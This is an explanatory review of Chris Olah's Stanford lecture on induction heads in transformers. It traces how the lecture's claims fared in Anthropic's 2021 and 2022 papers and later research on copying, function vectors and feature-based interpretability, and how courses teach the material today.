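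In his last slides, which he went through quickly because he was running out of time, Olah proposed thinking of induction heads as an "in-context nearest neighbors" algorithm. A nearest-neighbors algorithm predicts by finding the most similar past example and reusing its answer. For an induction head, the past examples are earlier places in the same text, and the answers are the tokens that came next. More text provides more examples, so predictions should improve as the text goes on. Olah thought this made it much more plausible that induction heads could explain the general abilities of large models, but he stressed that nobody knew whether they did.

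He then used the idea to explain why transformers get more from long contexts than LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of recurrent network. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, so its total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Comparing every token with every earlier one takes about 125,000 comparisons for 500 tokens, and about four times as many for a text twice as long. Olah said that even a clever search would need computation that grows faster than the length of the text, so an LSTM could not perform one.

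*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that LSTMs predict tokens early in the context as well as transformers do, but cannot match them on later tokens. Olah's explanation for this difference is less certain than the difference itself. For exact matches, a simple program could keep a table of which token last followed each token and look up the answer in one step, so its work would grow only in proportion to the length of the text. The harder problem for an LSTM would be fitting that table into its fixed memory. Olah's argument is more convincing for approximate matches, which a simple table cannot handle.

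The last slide linked induction heads to scaling laws, the regular way in which a model's error falls with more data, parameters or computation. Olah cited Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), which analyses about the simplest learner imaginable. It memorises every example with its label, recalls the label if the same item comes up again, and fails on anything new. After n examples, its expected error is

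E_n = Σ_i θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n

where θ_i is the probability of item i. Each term is the probability that the item has not appeared so far and comes up now. In many kinds of data, including words in text, a few items are very common and a great many are rare. If the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^−(α+1), the error falls roughly as n^−β, with β = α/(1 + α). For α = 1, β is one half, so four times as much data halves the error.

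Olah said that Hutter's arguments carry over exactly to induction heads, and work even better there than for ordinary training. The item in the toy model corresponds to the present token, the label to the token that followed it, and n to the amount of text so far. Hutter calls the toy model "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, but an induction head does look up earlier cases.

"Exactly" is too strong, though. The basic model assumes that items are drawn independently and that each always has the same label, but words in a text depend on one another and "D" can begin many names. Hutter extends the analysis to unreliable labels, but mentions nearest-neighbour methods only as a possible extension, to which some of the results might approximately transfer.

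### The closing questions

When the host asked what he planned to do next, Olah said he wanted to reverse engineer language models completely. He listed some things he did not understand, starting with MLP layers. He also wanted to know how models do arithmetic and how they keep track of several speakers in a dialogue, which he thought involved a basic theory of mind (an ability to represent what different people think).

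The host then asked Olah whether he could formalise the learning algorithm inside these models. Olah said there were roughly two algorithms. One is the copying found in one-layer models, which also appears in larger models, especially early in training. The other is the induction head, or in-context nearest neighbours. He said there might be more, but his "present theory" was that these two drive in-context learning. The recording ends after the host invites questions from the students.

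## What became of the lecture's claims, and its use in teaching

Anthropic published the lecture's material in two papers. The first, by Elhage and colleagues, appeared on 22 December 2021 and covered the one- and two-layer models. The second, by Olsson and colleagues, appeared on 8 March 2022 and covered the phase change and the larger models. In the lecture, Olah had said his present theory was that copying heads and induction heads drive in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues more cautiously hypothesized that induction heads, including those that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

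### What the 2022 paper added

Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations. Their small models have one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and their full-scale models range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The in-context learning score jumps after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, only 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. No scheduled change in the training settings seems to explain the timing. The 34 models are not fully independent, though, because all those that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order.

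Predictions of individual tokens also changed as the theory would suggest. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. During the phase change, the model got worse at predicting this "Mrs Potter", which is the mistake an induction head would make. It got much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times.

The paper also describes an experiment that gives a one-layer model what it lacks. Normally, a head in such a model cannot tell which token came before the one it attends to. Olsson and colleagues therefore mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it, and called the result a "smeared key":

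k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own number α during training, and σ converts it to a share between 0 and 1. If the share is 0.2, the key at "urs" in "Dursley" becomes a mix of 20% its original key and 80% the key at "D". A later "D" can then find "urs" without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier than usual.

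This is good evidence that the ability to match on the preceding token is what small models need for the jump. Olsson and colleagues were more cautious about large models, which might use other mechanisms as well or change mechanisms later in training. They graded their evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
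|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The strong grades depend mainly on ablations, which the group ran only on small models because of the compute required. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of a model's size, and the compute needed to test each head grows in proportion to the size. Ablating every head in a model 1,000 times larger would therefore take about 10,000 times as much compute. For large models, the group also had examples such as the pattern-matching head from the month-and-animal problem, but it graded these only as making the claim plausible.

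After the phase change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model have about the same in-context learning score, which was hard to explain. The larger model predicts better throughout the text, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score only measures improvement after token 50. The score therefore does little to explain why larger models are so much better at learning tasks from a prompt.

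### A replication and a correction

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication alongside the 2022 paper. Redwood had reliably found induction heads in its own two-layer attention-only models. To test the explanation of how these heads work, its researchers replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version. They then measured how much of the loss increase caused by removing the head this version avoided. A score of 100% would mean that it worked as well as the real head.

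For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of its effect. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches of the A B ... A pattern recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained. The basic account therefore describes the previous-token head much better than the induction head. These tests examined the mechanism in small models, so they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on it.

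Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, used the paper's behavioural definition to look for induction heads in public models. He found candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, so induction heads are not unique to models trained at Anthropic.

Olah later explained the bug that had distorted the 2021 paper's composition diagram. The group's software had to multiply several matrices and calculate the size of the product. To save time, it changed the order of multiplication, which is safe for eigenvalues but can change the size of the product. For example, two matrices can multiply to zero in one order but not in the other.

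The software accidentally measured how much heads build their queries from the same kind of information that the previous-token head has moved. Induction heads do this especially strongly, so the diagram highlighted them and hid other composition.

### Other heads that learn from examples

Several groups had reproduced the 2021 paper's general results by February 2023, when Olah added a summary of follow-up research to it. He also cited work by von Oswald and colleagues, who showed that a repeated mechanism resembling an induction head could fit a linear model to examples in the prompt by simulating gradient descent. Fitting a model goes beyond looking up the nearest example, but showing that a transformer can do this does not show that ordinary language models do.

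*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) raised a more direct problem. A function vector is an internal vector that represents the task shown by the examples in a prompt, such as naming a country's capital. In GPT-J, an open language model, the heads that contributed most to these vectors attended mainly to the answers in a prompt's examples, much as an induction head would. But on repeated random tokens, several of these heads did not behave like induction heads.

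An attention pattern alone is therefore not enough to identify an induction head, and an attention pattern was the visible evidence in Olah's month-and-animal demonstration. Olsson and colleagues tested the pattern-matching head in their version of the demonstration on random tokens. It scored 0.94 out of 1 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying, so it passed. The GPT-J result shows that other heads can do similar work without passing.

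*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined induction heads and function-vector heads in GPT-2 and Pythia models, including models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It treats the two kinds of head as distinct mechanisms with important correlations. Olah had allowed for algorithms beyond the two he described, and function-vector heads are a good candidate for a third.

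These findings do not directly contradict the 2022 paper, because they measure different things. The in-context learning score covers any gain in prediction from earlier text, while research on function vectors uses prompts with a few examples of a task. Olsson and colleagues had also warned that their case was stronger for the phase change than for the end of training. Induction heads could cause the early jump in the score, while other heads later do much of the computation for particular tasks.

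### Why the jump is sudden

Later experiments also looked at how induction heads form. A course chapter by Demidov and Goswami (2024), in *Induction*, describes one by Aditya Singh, Ted Moskovitz, Andrew Saxe and their colleagues. They trained a small model to match images of handwritten characters and copy the correct label. During training, they held selected parts of the computation in place and watched how the jump changed. They identified three parts that have to come together:

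- attending to the previous token and copying its information forward
- matching the present item with an earlier one
- copying the label to the output.

This helps explain why the change is abrupt, since an induction head needs all three parts to work. Demidov and Goswami caution that induction heads may not form the same way for more complex tasks.

*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) compares the change to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. In its experiments, the training loss fell quickly at first, but the models' ability to copy from the context lagged behind and then rose abruptly. Induction heads formed in shallow layers before deeper ones. Regularisation, which discourages overly complicated solutions and also encourages grokking, made copying develop faster or better.

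The similar timing across models may be less significant than it looked in the lecture. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, called that result "somewhat overblown". In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda (2024) reported preliminary experiments in which the timing seemed quite sensitive to the learning rate and to how the model represents position. Nanda still found it fascinating that the timing did not depend on model size.

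### Copying words and copying meanings

Olah's translation demonstration suggested that a single mechanism could copy both exact tokens and meanings. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found evidence for two separate mechanisms. Token-level induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept-level induction heads copy whole words. The concept-level heads learn to attend to the ends of multi-token words, where the model can have information about the complete word.

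Feucht and colleagues found that concept-level heads are responsible for tasks such as translating individual words, while token-level heads are vital for copying nonsense, which has no meaning. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The two kinds of head therefore work independently, and the researchers argue that concept-level heads may matter more for in-context learning in general.

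This supports Olah's view that induction can work on meanings, but it weakens the case that literal copying is the source of the more abstract abilities. The translation head in the 2022 paper does not fit neatly into either group. Its weak copying suggests a concept-level head, but it was also very good at prefix matching on random tokens. A single head may be able to do some of both, even if the model has two separate routes.

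### Training with more copying, or less

A stronger test is to change how much a model learns to copy and see whether its other abilities change too. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes an attempt to encourage induction by adding a small proportion of specially designed text snippets during training. The researchers kept the model's architecture, training objective and total computation the same, then measured the heads, performance on tasks with a few examples, and ordinary prediction. They concluded that signs of induction in a model are not enough. Heads that score well on a copying test may not be the parts on which in-context learning depends.

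*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) takes the opposite approach, with a training method called HAPAX that masks selected positions in the text to weaken the signal for copying. In a test on 1,000 sequences of repeated random tokens, this training led to much less copying. The researchers also masked the same number of positions at random as a control, which showed that the choice of positions mattered as well as the number.

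The HAPAX model copied much less but still developed more abstract kinds of in-context learning, without the usual sudden change in the loss. This is the most serious challenge to the lecture's argument, because it separates literal copying, the sudden change and abstract in-context learning, which normally appear together.

A defender of Olah's theory could reply that HAPAX reduced copying but did not eliminate it. Olah's broader idea also included heads that match and copy meanings, and suppressing exact repetition would not necessarily remove those. But this defense means abandoning the simplest version of the theory, in which models first learn to copy tokens and their more abstract abilities grow out of that. The experiment suggests that models can learn much of the more abstract behavior without token copying.

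In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested models on prompts where copying the ending of a nearby example gives the wrong answer, and the correct answer requires combining information from the prompt. In SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, they chose ten heads that favoured the copied answer and penalised their attention to it. That attention fell almost to zero, but the model still never generated the correct answer, so copying had not been hiding an ability that the model already had.

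The researchers then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2 on a billion more tokens. Training on real passages that defined a term and later used it made no difference. But when synthetic exercises made up 3% of the training text, the model's preference for copying had reversed by the first checkpoint. Yang and colleagues concluded that the model had to be trained to combine information, and that showing it definitions or suppressing copying could not replace that training.

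### From attention heads to features

Olah said in the lecture that he did not understand MLP layers, which contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In his February 2023 summary, he called the lack of progress on them the biggest weakness of the 2021 paper. He and his colleagues suspected that most neurons are hard to interpret because of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts.

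Researchers therefore turned from neurons to features, patterns of activity that each represent one concept. They find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity using only a few features at a time. Nanda recounts that Anthropic first applied the method to a one-layer model and then to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

In 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which uses attribution graphs to show how features influence one another as a model produces a particular answer. Josh Batson, who led Anthropic's work on circuits, lectured on the paper at Stanford's *CS25* on 13 May that year. He discussed planning, reasoning, hallucination, and whether a model's stated reasoning matches what it actually does, among other topics. Olah had started from the parameters of models small enough to analyze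 almost completely. Batson instead discussed particular behaviours of a large model, which is closer to the original goal but gives a less complete account of the model as a whole.

### The recording and its audience

Stanford released the recording of Olah's lecture in July 2022, eight months after the talk and four months after the second paper. Some catalogues list it as "Stanford Seminar 2022", although Olah gave the lecture in 2021.

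The lecture's audience seems to have been modest. A site that reposts videos showed about 15,000 plays for the recording roughly two years after its release. Stanford's *cs25 v4* (2024) page lists more than 500,000 views for Andrej Karpathy's introduction to transformers and around a million for the whole series. Stanford's *Recordings* page, which lists a selection of the talks, includes Geoffrey Hinton's lecture but not Olah's.

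*CS25 Transformers United* (Yoshikawa, 2022), a set of slides reviewing all ten recordings for members of a research lab, gives the clearest account of someone learning from the video. Yoshikawa spent more than four hours on each lecture. He or she found Olah's general framework understandable and the mathematical breakdown of attention interesting, but the details hard to follow because the talk was fast and did little to explain its diagrams. Yoshikawa added the 2022 paper as further reading and starred two other lectures as recommended.

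There is little other evidence that people teach from the recording, and none of the 2025 and 2026 course materials described below assign it.

### What courses use instead

Several courses assign the papers directly. In spring 2026, UChicago devoted a class to transformer circuits. Students read the 2021 paper up to the section on two-layer models, then the 2022 paper through its main arguments. They therefore learned about skip-trigrams from the first paper and about induction heads mainly from the second.

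In his February 2026 lecture *Interpretability*, Minneker follows the 2021 paper's order, from zero-layer to two-layer models. In one exercise, students use a small table to work out what a model with no attention predicts after "the" or "sat". Peters taught the induction head as a puzzle in *Lecture 14* of an autumn 2025 course on natural language processing. Students have to explain how a model that can attend to an earlier "A" can predict the "B" that followed it. The previous-token head's copying step makes this possible.

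That step is easy to get wrong. One of Minneker's diagrams places the previous-token head's work at the second "A", but the crucial work happens earlier, at the "B" that followed the first "A". Demidov and Goswami describe the previous-token head as searching the text for an earlier occurrence, but in the mechanism Olah described, that head only looks back one position and the induction head does the searching. Peters's version is closer to the original and would be good preparation for the lecture.

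Other courses have moved on to newer methods. UC Berkeley's spring 2026 reading group, *AI Interpretability*, assigned Olah's earlier work on vision models and Anthropic's 2025 "Biology" paper, but neither of the papers based on the lecture. Stanford offered an interpretability course for the first time that spring and received more than 200 applications. The course emphasised experiments that change a model's internal activity and measure the effect, and Nanda was one of the guest speakers.

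### Companion videos and guides

When reading lists recommend a video by Olah on this subject, it is often from a series Anthropic released alongside the 2021 paper rather than this lecture. The paper links to the relevant videos section by section. A 2023 course from BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, pointed students to these "associated videos". The online post *transformer circuits* refers readers to "Chris's video" in that series for an explanation of induction heads.

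Transformer Circuits' *Transformer Circuit Videos* page describes the series as very informal early thinking for colleagues at other institutions. It also says that the videos may contain errors and that the paper has superseded the first few. The Stanford lecture has the advantage of covering the whole argument in an hour, with questions from people new to it.

Nanda has produced much of the more accessible material. His *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* explains that papers in the field are often well written but not designed to introduce it. *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a three-hour video, talks through the 2021 paper and points out which parts are confusing and which may not replicate. A later video with Charles Frye, *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, covers part of the 2022 paper and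 is meant to be accessible to people who have not read it. Callum McDougall's guide, *Induction heads*, uses diagrams to build up the mechanism step by step.

In his 2024 reading list, Nanda calls the 2021 paper an "absolute classic" and recommends close study of the residual stream, the QK and OV circuits, skip-trigram bugs and induction heads. He suggests skipping the tensor products and eigenvalues, which he thinks take too much effort for what they teach. He also warns that the paper somewhat overstates how fully anyone can understand even tiny attention-only models. He lists the 2022 paper only as a bonus because he thinks no important later work has properly built on it. A newcomer to the lecture could likewise concentrate on the examples and return to the algebra only if they want to do this kind of analysis themselves.
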